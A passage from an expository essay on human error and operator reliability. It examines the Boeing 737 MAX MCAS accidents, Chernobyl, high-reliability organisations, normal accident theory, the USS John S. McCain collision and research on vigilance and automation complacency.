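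Leveson concludes that operator behaviour "is a product of the environment in which it occurs", and that the way to reduce error is to change the environment. Training and procedures are also part of that environment, so the principle is too broad to help a company choose between redesigning the panel and improving the course. It is easier to test the narrower claim that, in a particular accident, the designers relied on a response that typical trained people do not give. The Boeing 737 MAX is an unusually well-documented case.

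### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX is the latest generation of an airliner that American regulators first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of the previous generation, the 737 NG, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when the wings were already meeting the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When the flaps were retracted, the autopilot was off and the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

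Two American investigations looked at how Boeing had designed and tested the 737 MAX. The National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which is much harsher in tone.

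A sensor on each side of the aircraft's nose measured the angle, but MCAS used only one of them per flight, so a single false reading could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. To end the cycle, they had to flip two "cutout" switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, and then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

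The NTSB examined three flights on which this happened:

| Flight | Error in the left sensor | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | About 20° | Corrected MCAS several times, then used the cutout switches | Landed safely in Jakarta |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Corrected MCAS more than 20 times, the last few times only partly | Crashed; 189 dead |
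| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Used the cutout switches, then apparently reconnected the motor | Crashed; 157 dead |

The two Lion Air flights were on the same aircraft. A mechanic had fitted a replacement sensor just before the first of them.

### Four seconds

Manufacturers rate each possible failure by its consequences, from "minor" through "major" and "hazardous" to "catastrophic". The rating determines how much protection the design needs. Under guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, no single failed part should be able to cause a catastrophe.

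Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce the pilots' control or add to their workload. The rating depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing told the NTSB it had assumed that they would readily recognise the movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls, and would correct it at once. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would treat it as a "runaway stabiliser", a known emergency with a procedure that ends with the cutout switches. According to the House committee, Boeing expected this response within four seconds. A "major" rating did not require a second sensor, so Boeing's estimate of the pilots' reaction time helped to decide how much hardware the aircraft would have.

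FAA guidance permitted the assumption, but an international panel of regulators that reviewed the certification found no studies to support the FAA's figures for how fast pilots recognise and react to a failure. The panel noted that pilots may take much longer in real accidents.

Boeing also had a warning from its own simulator. In 2012, two of its test pilots faced a runaway stabiliser during a tight turn. One, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer emailed to ask whether Boeing should design for the possibility that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated the ten-second finding. The committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about it, although no rule required Boeing to do so.

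How two pilots reacted in a tight turn is little evidence of how airline crews would react while climbing after take-off. Still, both were test pilots taking part in a test, and they had only one problem to deal with.

In June 2016, after a test flight, another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS movements were a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot could fight the system and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". This is close to what happened to Lion Air 610. Boeing's engineers and test pilots nevertheless judged repeated movements no worse than a single one, because they assumed the crew would fully correct each one. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that two uncorrected movements made the control column too heavy to move.

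### What the simulator left out

For the safety assessment, Boeing's engineers made the simulator's stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study their response to the movement, whatever had caused it.

With a real sensor failure, they would have had much more to deal with. On all three flights, the false angle also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Other alerts warned that the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. An ordinary runaway stabiliser produces none of these alarms. The stick shaker started around take-off, while MCAS could not act until the pilots had retracted the flaps, so the pilots were already dealing with an apparent stall and unreliable instruments when the movement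 Boeing had tested began.

Although Boeing's method was reasonable for isolating one variable, it was a poor way to predict what a crew would do, because the test included only one problem. The crew's hardest task was to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

Under the SPAR-H multipliers from the first section, highly trained operators with misleading displays would misdiagnose the problem 25% of the time, compared with 1% for normally trained operators with good displays. The figures are rough, but the experts who chose them evidently did not believe that training could make up for misleading displays.

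### What the NTSB recommended

In September 2019 the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alarms would affect pilots' responses. It made seven recommendations, all to the FAA:

- Boeing should reassess every 737 MAX system for which it had assumed an immediate and correct response to an unwanted control movement, taking into account all the alarms that could accompany the failure.
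- Makers of other American-certified airliners should do the same, and the FAA should alert foreign regulators to the problem.
- The FAA should develop methods to check assumptions about pilots' responses, and then write those methods into its rules.
- It should set standards for cockpit systems that tell pilots which problem to deal with first, and then require such systems on airliners.

The NTSB compared the crews' confusion with that of the pilots of Air France 447, who had also not been led to the right procedure by fault messages. Where a reassessment found a weakness, manufacturers could respond with better design, procedures or training, or some combination. The NTSB did not ask them to stop relying on pilots.

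The recommendation on methods was overdue. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had reported that there was no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design, and that the available qualitative methods were not "very satisfactory".

### Why Boeing wanted no simulator training

Boeing was competing with a new Airbus, the A320neo, and many of Boeing's customers already employed thousands of pilots who flew the 737 NG. If those pilots could move to the MAX after a short computer course, known as Level B training, the airlines would save money and could put the aircraft into service sooner. Simulators were scarce even in January 2020, when there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world and American Airlines had one for the 4,200 pilots who flew its 737s.

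Boeing's December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines set a financial penalty for missing this goal. Boeing would pay Southwest $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably, and would also cover the cost of any simulator training the FAA required. The House committee estimated that Boeing could owe nearly $400 million, based on Southwest's orders and options as of 2019.

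The goal of avoiding training affected the design as well as the course. In 2013 an engineer proposed a display of computed airspeed that pilots could use to cross-check the measured airspeed. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to a simulator requirement.

MCAS posed the same commercial risk. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system because, according to the minutes of their meeting, a "new function" might mean more certification work and more training. On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser further. Within hours, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated only far outside normal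 flight. The FAA officials who gave permission learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

This looks like concealment, and the committee uses that word. But it found no evidence that Forkner knew about the redesign, and it could not establish whether the two decisions were connected. In 2014 he had helped give Southwest a presentation that described MCAS. He may have believed what he told the FAA, in which case Boeing's staff understood the aircraft differently from one another.

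Supporters of the training explanation can reasonably argue that this accident supports their view too. Most MAX pilots did not know that the system existed, and they could have learned about it in a course. In January 2020 Boeing itself recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. But no airline could have provided the missing training alone, because it did not know what to teach. A simulator session would also have been of limited use if, as in Boeing's test, the stabiliser had moved while every other instrument behaved normally.

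### Would a better crew have recovered?

During development, Boeing held that crews could manage a false sensor reading with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". After the Lion Air crash, some officials blamed the crew. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told two members of Congress in February 2019 that the crash was a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance.

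The previous day's flight is the best evidence for this position. Its crew had the same aircraft, faulty sensor and alarms. They used the runaway stabiliser procedure, as Boeing had assumed pilots would, and flew on to Jakarta. Lion Air also had a reputation for hiring inexperienced pilots, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016.

The critics' argument is even stronger for the second crash. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered a flight manual change that described the signs of a false angle reading and told pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew did set the switches to cutout. But about half a minute before the crash, the stabiliser responded to electric commands again, which suggests that the crew had reconnected the motor. MCAS then lowered the nose again, and they did not recover.

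On the successful Lion Air flight, a third pilot was riding in the cockpit as a passenger. According to the House committee, this pilot recognised what was happening and told the other two what to do. Someone who isn't flying the plane or answering the radio has more attention for diagnosis, and airlines don't normally carry such a person. Even with this help, the crew corrected several MCAS movements before using the switches, so they did not meet the four-second assumption either.

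The captain of that flight also turned the motor back on. The problem returned almost immediately, so he switched the motor off again. Leveson thinks operators need to experiment like this to understand a machine. The Ethiopian crew apparently also turned the motor back on before they died, and it now looks like a breach of procedure. Their aircraft was badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. They may have wanted the motor back to relieve the load, though nobody can be sure. It would be unfair to call the captain's action sensible and theirs incompetent merely because of how the flights ended.

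The pilots' experience is limited evidence for either side. Both Lion Air 610 pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. The Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500, but his first officer had only 207. Air France 447 showed that pilots can have many total hours and still have little practice in the skill an emergency requires. The Ethiopian captain had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator.

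Dan Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress that it was "presumptuous" to claim that American-trained pilots would have avoided the accidents. He had an obvious interest in defending pilots. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, accepted that pilots must be able to handle an unexpected emergency, but thought designers should first give them aircraft without "inadvertent traps". Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the NTSB, said that a manufacturer that sells aircraft worldwide has to allow for the pilots who will fly them there.

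Sumwalt's point is the hardest for the critics to answer, because the FAA's own rules did not allow a design to depend on exceptional skill. If an excellent crew would have saved both aircraft, that would be a good reason to train more crews to that standard, but it would not justify a safety assessment that assumed every crew already met it.

A simple calculation also suggests that the problem was not limited to two weak crews. If typical crews lost the aircraft in 5% of such failures, the chance of at least two losses in three failures would be about 0.7%. This is only a rough guide, since investigators chose these flights because of the crashes, and it is quite possible that other crews recovered without anyone hearing of it. After the successful Lion Air flight, for example, the captain reported the speed and altitude warnings but did not mention the stabiliser or the cutout switches,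 and the next day's crew took off without knowing about them.

### Chernobyl, revised

The official account of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 changed in a similar way. That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that operators had caused the explosion by violating rules during a test, and an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency largely accepted this in its first report, INSAG-1. An agency analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* thought it "certainly was human error". Six years later the group revised its view in INSAG-7, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), and put more emphasis on the reactor's design and on a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. Some of the supposed violations, such as prolonged operation below 700 megawatts, had broken no rule. The operators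 had broken the limit on withdrawing control rods, and the group still thought they had shown bad judgment in changing the test on the spot and starting it at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700. But they lacked vital information. They did not know that withdrawing too many rods made the reactor unstable. They thought the limit served to keep the power evenly distributed, and the computer that calculated how close they were to it was 50 metres from their console and took 10 to 15 minutes. They had not learned the nature and causes of a 1975 accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad. They had also not been told that control rods entering the core from their fully raised position could at first increase the reaction in its lower part, so the emergency shutdown may have helped to destroy the reactor. Staff at another plant had discovered this flaw in 1983, but the designers had not corrected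 it, and no amount of practice at the emergency shutdown would have removed the danger.

### Put someone else in the seat

Under the design explanation, a test for any accident is whether a typical trained operator would have done better with the same alarms and the same time. If so, it makes sense to look at how this operator differed, such as a missed course or a lack of recent practice. If not, replacing the operator with another from the same pool would achieve little.

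If typical operators would also fail, that does not prove the design was at fault, because they may share a gap in their training, as many crews probably did at the time of Air France 447. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give some crews the missing training and others a better display, and see which group improved more. The training explanation is more useful if a short course is enough, but if well-trained crews still fail, the designers have asked too much of them.

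A manufacturer can run the basic test on a new aircraft before anyone is hurt, by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator, making the sensor fail rather than moving the stabiliser, and letting every alarm sound. If sixty crews flew without a loss, the rule of three from the first section would put the failure probability below about 5%. Those sessions would have cost very little compared with the $400 million that Boeing stood to owe a single customer.

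Crews who expect a drill would still make the design look safer than it is, so the manufacturer would learn more from a failure than from a clean result. The pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond in 2012 was a Boeing test pilot in a Boeing simulator, and airline crews with passengers on board were unlikely to be quicker.

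## The view that organisations make operators reliable or unreliable

Some researchers think that an employer largely determines how reliable its operators are, through staffing, time to practise, checks between colleagues and how managers react to bad news. They think so because poor training and poor design both start with decisions made inside organisations. For example, someone at Air France chose its pilots' simulator exercises, and managers at Boeing decided that a short computer course was enough for the 737 MAX. The best-known evidence for this view comes from aircraft carriers, where very young crews do very dangerous work with few serious accidents.

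### Flight operations at sea

In 1984 three academics at Berkeley began studying what became known as high-reliability organisations, which ran hazardous operations but had few accidents. They were the political scientist and former Marine Corps pilot Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*.

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described what they saw on two US Navy carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*. One officer told them to imagine San Francisco Airport shrunk to a single short runway that rocks from side to side, with aircraft landing and taking off at the same time. The officer also told them to imagine it run by 20-year-olds, half of whom have never seen an aeroplane close up.

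The researchers also studied air traffic control and a Californian electricity grid, where managers rely on careful selection, long training and stable teams. Controllers also keep aircraft miles apart, so a mistake need not cause a collision. Aircraft carriers have much less room for error, and their crews turn over quickly. About half the officers leave each year. Nearly the whole crew changes every 40 months. On a ship that feeds some six thousand people, as Roberts puts it in *Organizing for Reliability*, that means about five newcomers a day.

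Schools ashore teach these newcomers only the basics. The Navy's manuals cover individual tasks and warn against past mistakes, but nobody has written down how to make the whole ship work, and no two carriers are quite alike. Rochlin and colleagues found three reasons why the knowledge survives anyway:

- Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, spend many years in one speciality and move between similar ships.
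- Many officers and some of the crew have served on other carriers, though in other jobs.
- People arrive and leave continually, even during a deployment, so newcomers always join a crew that already knows the routine.

Almost everyone on board is therefore teaching someone while learning from someone else. A typical lieutenant commander is mastering one job, training juniors and preparing for the next post. The researchers even thought that the turnover helped, because a stable crew can become complacent. On a carrier, young officers keep questioning old habits, and the chiefs have to defend those habits.

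This works only while the chain is unbroken. After a major refit, a carrier needs a long training period, called a workup, before it can deploy. The Navy once shortened a workup by two weeks to save money, and the crew had to finish training in the middle of a difficult exercise. They managed it, but Rochlin and colleagues thought the risks were visibly higher.

### One wrong setting in a million

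The arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft, is the clearest example of how a carrier's crew check each other. Sailors adjust four braking engines for each aircraft's weight. If they set an engine for too high a weight, the cable can tear out the tailhook, and if they set it too low, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck.

A separate team sets each engine by hand. Two other stations repeat the settings, and up to a dozen people may be listening on the radio. The experienced ones hardly follow the words but react at once to anything that departs from the routine. By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had taken 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings, without a recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Senior sailors recalled six or seven serious errors in the whole fleet in twenty years. The researchers therefore estimated about one uncorrected,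 serious error per million settings.

The SPAR-H method uses an assumed error rate of one per thousand for an ordinary action. If the sailors who set the engines made errors at that rate, their colleagues would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 wrong settings. Two independent checkers who each missed one error in 30 would come close, so an organisation can be far more reliable than any of its members.

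It is unknown whether this happened on the carriers, because the Navy did not record wrong settings that somebody corrected in time. The sailors may have made many errors that others caught, or hardly any. Records of those corrections would show how much of the result was due to individual skill and how much to the checks.

A carrier has a steep hierarchy, but events on the flight deck happen too fast for anyone to go through it. Even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority and the duty to stop flight operations if they see something wrong. Superiors may criticise the decision afterwards, but they do not punish a sailor for a false alarm.

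### From carriers to general principles

The psychologist Karl Weick tried to identify what such organisations have in common. In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987), he argued that as technology becomes more complex, the people running it need more varied ways of understanding it, which depends on good communication and sensible delegation. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, called the result "collective mindfulness". On their account, an organisation is reliable only while its people keep making it so, from one moment to the next.

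Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later set out five principles for managers. People in a reliable organisation treat small errors as signs that something larger may be wrong. They distrust simple explanations, keep track of what is happening at the front line, and practise recovering from surprises. When trouble comes, they let whoever knows most about the problem decide, regardless of rank.

This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it has a weakness. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that had succeeded and described how they worked. Without a comparison group of similar organisations that failed, it is hard to know which habits mattered. Naval aviation did become safer. According to Flight Safety Australia, the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and only seven in 2015. But in that time it also acquired angled flight decks and better landing aids, so some of the improvement came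 from better design.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. He began developing his theory after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises it in terms of two properties of a system.

A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or expected. The operators either cannot see the resulting sequence of events or cannot immediately make sense of it. A system is tightly coupled when its parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one quickly affects the rest. A loosely coupled system has enough slack to absorb a fault while people work out what to do.

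Operators can manage either property alone. They can eventually understand a confusing fault if it develops slowly, and they can rehearse a response to a fast one if they know what to expect. When a system has both properties, small faults can combine into something unfamiliar and spread before anyone understands it. Perrow called the result a normal accident because such a system will produce one sooner or later.

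Training cannot solve this because there are too many combinations of faults to rehearse. A plant with 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs of simultaneous faults and 161,700 sets of three. A crew that rehearsed one pair every working day would need about twenty years to get through the pairs alone. Engineers can dismiss most combinations as harmless, but Perrow was worried about the ones they dismiss wrongly, which even a perfectly trained crew would not have been taught to handle.

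Perrow also doubted that backups would help, since every added safeguard is another part that can interact with the others. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that nobody should build such a system if an accident in it would be catastrophic.

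### What both theories leave out

Dulac, Marais and Leveson, all engineers at MIT, disagreed with both sides. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) had already published a similar critique in *Organization Studies*.

They thought that the carriers and control centres did not contradict Perrow, because by his definitions these systems were neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart. The researchers were aboard the carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert a landing. La Porte and a colleague, Paula Consolini, had themselves written in 1991 that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". NASA's engineers, by contrast, had spent two decades studying the foam that broke off the Space Shuttle's fuel tank and still did not fully understand it.

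The rule that anyone can stop flight operations also looks less impressive because a sailor on deck can make only one kind of decision, to abort, and aborting is nearly always safe. In a system without such a safe default, people who act alone on what they can see may make things worse. Dulac and colleagues cite the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where the people responsible for the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable each made decisions without knowing how these would affect the others' decisions.

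Their more basic objection was that reliability is not the same as safety. A reliable part does what its specification requires, but the specification may be wrong. NASA apparently lost the Mars Polar Lander because its legs produced a stray signal as they unfolded, and the software registered this as a landing and shut the engines down too early. The legs and the software both worked as intended. Operators can likewise cause an accident by following their instructions, as at Three Mile Island. They can also prevent one by breaking their instructions, which makes them safe but, strictly speaking, unreliable.

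Dulac and colleagues thought Perrow had given up too soon. They agreed with him about backups but argued that engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. They added that engineers can protect against accidents without predicting every cause, as they do when they fit lifeboats to a ship.

### How the high-reliability researchers can answer

Roberts has since conceded part of the point about scope. She wrote in *Organizing for Reliability* that the original research looked at subunits, which did not necessarily represent the whole organisation. A carrier has tasks other than flight operations, such as navigation. On this view, the research found that the US Navy's flight decks were high-reliability organisations, but not that the Navy as a whole was one.

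The 1987 paper also contains answers to some of the other objections. Dulac and colleagues held that carriers in peacetime had no conflict between safety and other goals, but Rochlin and colleagues had written that flight operations involved more tension between safety and efficiency than any other activity they studied. Rochlin and colleagues also thought that probably nobody in the Navy was familiar with every task on a carrier, which seems to conflict with La Porte's later remark about nearly complete knowledge. The crew may have understood each machine completely without understanding the whole ship.

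The critics also wrongly cite the grounding of the *Enterprise* as evidence that combat conditions make carriers less reliable. According to Rochlin and colleagues, the ship ran aground off San Diego, perhaps partly because of an unusually demanding exercise. This correction doesn't help the high-reliability researchers much, because it means that one of the two carriers they had chosen as a model ran aground in peacetime, under the kind of pressure to do too much at once that they were warning about.

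The idea that people must keep working to make an organisation reliable helps to explain such lapses, but it also makes the theory hard to refute. If a supposedly reliable organisation has an accident, the theory's defenders can always say that the organisation had stopped being mindful. A fair test needs a definition of good organisation that investigators can apply without knowing whether an accident followed.

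### USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer *John S. McCain* entered the Singapore Strait, one of the busiest shipping lanes in the world. At 5:19 the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time, so he ordered a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take over the speed. The two sat next to each other at a touchscreen console.

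While transferring the throttles, someone accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman found he could no longer steer and reported a loss of steering. "Steering was never physically lost", according to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*.

The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to stay on course. The transfer centred it, and the ship began to turn left. The captain ordered the crew to slow down, but the transfer had also uncoupled the two propellers' throttles, and the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller. The right one kept pushing for another 68 seconds, which made the turn sharper. The attempt to slow down, usually the cautious choice, helped put the ship in the path of a tanker, the *Alnic MC*. The tanker hit the ship at 5:24, killing ten sailors and injuring 48.

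The NTSB concluded, in findings reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB report McCain collision*, that pressing an emergency button on the console would have restored the steering and probably prevented the collision. The helmsman thought the button would send control to a backup station in the stern. The officer in charge of the watch told him to go on to the next step because she believed the steering was already in its backup mode.

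### Who was on the bridge

Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea* collects the investigators' findings about the people on watch. The helmsman had enlisted six months before the collision, and the officer in charge of the watch had qualified for that job three weeks before it. The officer giving the helmsman steering orders had been commissioned in June and had joined the ship a week later.

The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate supervising the two sailors at the console were on loan from the cruiser *Antietam*, which had a different steering system. The *Antietam* was under repair after running aground in Tokyo Bay that January, and the loan was meant to give its sailors time at sea. The captain signed the boatswain's mate's qualification card the day the mate arrived. Navy Times' *Sailors driving the McCain were not qualified to be on watch* (2017) reported that nobody had trained the borrowed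 sailors on the *McCain*'s steering system.

The ship's own sailors were not much better prepared. They could qualify for the helm without showing that they could transfer control from one station to another, and the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how. The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain collision human error led to loss of helm* noted that even the most senior officer responsible for these training standards lacked a general understanding of how to transfer control.

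The fourteen people on the *McCain*'s bridge had averaged about five hours' rest in the previous day. Displays visible from almost anywhere on the bridge showed what each propeller was doing, but nobody noticed for over a minute that the propellers didn't match. A dozen people listening to the arresting-gear settings on an aircraft carrier can catch an error because they know what a correct setting sounds like. The fourteen on the *McCain* all had the same gap in their knowledge, so having more people watching added little.

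### How far up the blame goes

According to the Navy's report, the collision happened because the watch team lost track of the situation, broke the rules for avoiding collisions, and did not know the steering and propulsion systems well enough. The captain later pleaded guilty to negligence.

In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the NTSB gave the probable cause as the Navy's "lack of effective operational oversight", which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the crew's mistakes only as contributing factors, whereas the investigators of the Cali crash had given the pilots' mistakes as the probable cause.

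The same report also contains evidence for the design explanation. The NTSB found that the touchscreens had made the errors more likely. The crew was also using a backup mode that let any station take control by itself, whereas the normal mode required someone at each station to act. The captain preferred the backup mode because he thought it gave more direct control, and other captains had told him they preferred it too. In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would go back to mechanical controls, and the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers* quoted an admiral who called the helm system "overly complex".

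The sailors lacked training and the console was badly designed. The organisational explanation has to show why the US Navy put those sailors at that console. The best evidence is in the Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), which a senior command completed two months after the collision.

The *McCain* had recently received the new steering system in a refit. Three months before the work began, the Navy sent the ship an assessment of the training the change would require, but the assessment left out the enlisted sailors who stand watch at the helm. The reviewers compared this with the instructions for a submarine about to have a refit, which listed the qualifications that the new equipment cancelled and set out a plan for earning them again. The Navy therefore already knew how to handle such a change, but had not required it for destroyers.

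Ships based in Japan also had more and more missions and less time to train. By June 2017, 37% of the training certifications of the cruisers and destroyers there had expired, more than five times the share two years earlier, according to testimony quoted in the US *Senate Hearing 115-733*. Headquarters asked for a plan to deal with each lapse. Almost all the plans gave lack of time as the cause and proposed to reschedule the training. Meanwhile, the ships kept completing their missions, and commanders wrongly took this as proof that their decisions had been sound.

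### The same navy, thirty years apart

Rochlin and colleagues warned in 1987 that the Navy was a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit it was not ready until it was far too late. The reviewers used the same phrase in 2017. The *McCain*'s crew was also young and had many newcomers, so youth and turnover cannot explain why one group performed well and the other badly.

| | Carrier flight decks, 1980s | The *McCain*'s bridge, 2017 |
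|---|---|---|
| Who passes on the knowledge | Chiefs with years on similar ships | Few people, since the system was new |
| Practice | Weeks of workup before deployment | Little time, and no test of transferring control |
| Cross-checks | Up to a dozen people who know the right setting | Fourteen people, none of whom saw the mismatch in time |
| Objecting | Any sailor can stop operations | Senior officers did not question the captain's order |

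The Berkeley researchers' own account fits the destroyer surprisingly well. They had found that continuity breaks during a major refit, and the *McCain* had just had one, as had two of the other three ships in that year's accidents. Its console was new, so the chiefs could not pass on experience with it.

The flight deck's reliability does not show that carriers as a whole are better run than destroyers. Rochlin and colleagues mention in a footnote that a carrier's navigation bridge works by more formal rules than its flight deck, and that Roberts thought the bridge would benefit from the deck's freedom to intervene. The 2017 review also lists the faults that inspectors found in navigation equipment. These averaged 6 per ship for submarines, 35 for cruisers, destroyers and minesweepers, and 68 for carriers and amphibious ships, which were grouped together. Large ships have more equipment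 that can go wrong, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that the flight deck's habits had spread to the rest of the ship.

Perrow's theory fits less well. The steering and throttles did interact in a way that confused the crew, who had under five minutes to work out what was happening. But the designers had intended control to move between stations, and anyone who knew the console could have explained what had happened. The crew did not understand it because nobody had taught them, whereas Perrow's normal accidents involve interactions that nobody understands well enough to teach.

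### What a pure training view would miss

On the organisational view, a better course on the new console would help for a while and then shrink, because whatever led the organisation to cut the old training would lead it to cut the new training too. An earlier internal Navy review, the Balisle report, concluded that years of cost-cutting had made ships less ready by reducing crews and shortening courses for new officers. The Navy restored some of the people and training, yet by 2017 the certifications of the ships in Japan were lapsing again.

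If the organisational view is right, accidents should also cluster in overstretched organisations, even when they involve different skills. In under seven months of 2017, four Navy ships in the western Pacific had accidents. The *Antietam* dragged towards a shoal while anchoring, the *Lake Champlain* turned in front of a fishing boat, the *Fitzgerald* crossed a shipping lane without tracking the traffic, and the *McCain*'s crew misused their console. Training on the console would not have helped prevent the other three accidents. This evidence isn't decisive, because weak basic training in seamanship could have contributed to all four.

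Expired certificates should also give warning before an accident, but a company that tests its operators only after a course would miss that warning. However, with 37% of certifications expired across the Japan-based force, many ships that had no accidents must have had lapses too. Investigators who look for poor oversight can find it behind almost any accident, just as they can nearly always find a broken rule. Showing that lapses predict accidents would require comparing the ships that had accidents with those that did not.

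The usual methods for estimating human error probably understate the organisation's part. SPAR-H treats poor work processes, low training and a missing procedure as separate conditions, and gives the missing procedure by far the largest multiplier. On the *McCain*, the Navy was responsible for all three. An analyst who counted only the poor work processes against the Navy would attribute a small share of the risk to it, but one who also asked why the sailors had no training and no procedure would attribute most of the remaining risk to it too.

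A real test would give many ships the same course but protect time for practice and sleep on only half of them. If both halves improved equally and stayed better, the training view would be enough to explain the results. The Navy ran no such test. It had already carried out more than 100 recommendations by the time the NTSB reported in August 2019, according to Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019). That was probably the right response to seventeen deaths in two collisions, but it means nobody will be able to tell which changes worked.

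## The view that people cannot reliably watch a machine that rarely fails

Displays on the bridge of the *John S. McCain* showed for over a minute that the two propellers did not match, but none of the fourteen people there noticed. Under the explanations so far, the cause would be their training, their console or the navy that put them there. Some psychologists think people are bad at watching for rare faults whatever their employer does, and Bainbridge called the task impossible.

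If that is right, training helps less than one would hope, because operators can't respond to a failure they haven't noticed. Suppose an operator notices 70% of failures and handles 95% of those correctly. The operator failure probability is then 1 − 0.70 × 0.95, or 33.5%. A course that made the handling perfect would only lower it to 30%. Lowering it much further would require the operator to notice more failures, and experiments since the 1940s suggest that this is hard to teach.

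### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test in which people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step.

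Mackworth published his results in 1948. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly, according to the National Research Council's *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. In later experiments it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

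A fall of 10% is modest, and Mackworth's double steps came every few minutes, so the clock test is weak evidence about failures years apart. The decline also depends on the task. Stronger signals have reduced it, and it hardly appeared in some experiments with very complex displays, although people missed signals throughout.

Practice can help too. In a 1981 experiment, Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred trials, until they could detect the target almost without effort, and their performance then held steady for the whole watch. Such training is useful for operators who have to spot one particular signal, but less so for a failure that nobody has described, because operators can't practice detecting it.

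### When the machine is usually right

Mackworth's participants only had to watch a clock, but most operators have other work to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

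After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at catching its failures than people with the variable one. This is automation complacency, in which people check a machine less because it has usually been right. Some participants had a constant routine that performed poorly, so the result suggests that predictability matters as well as quality.

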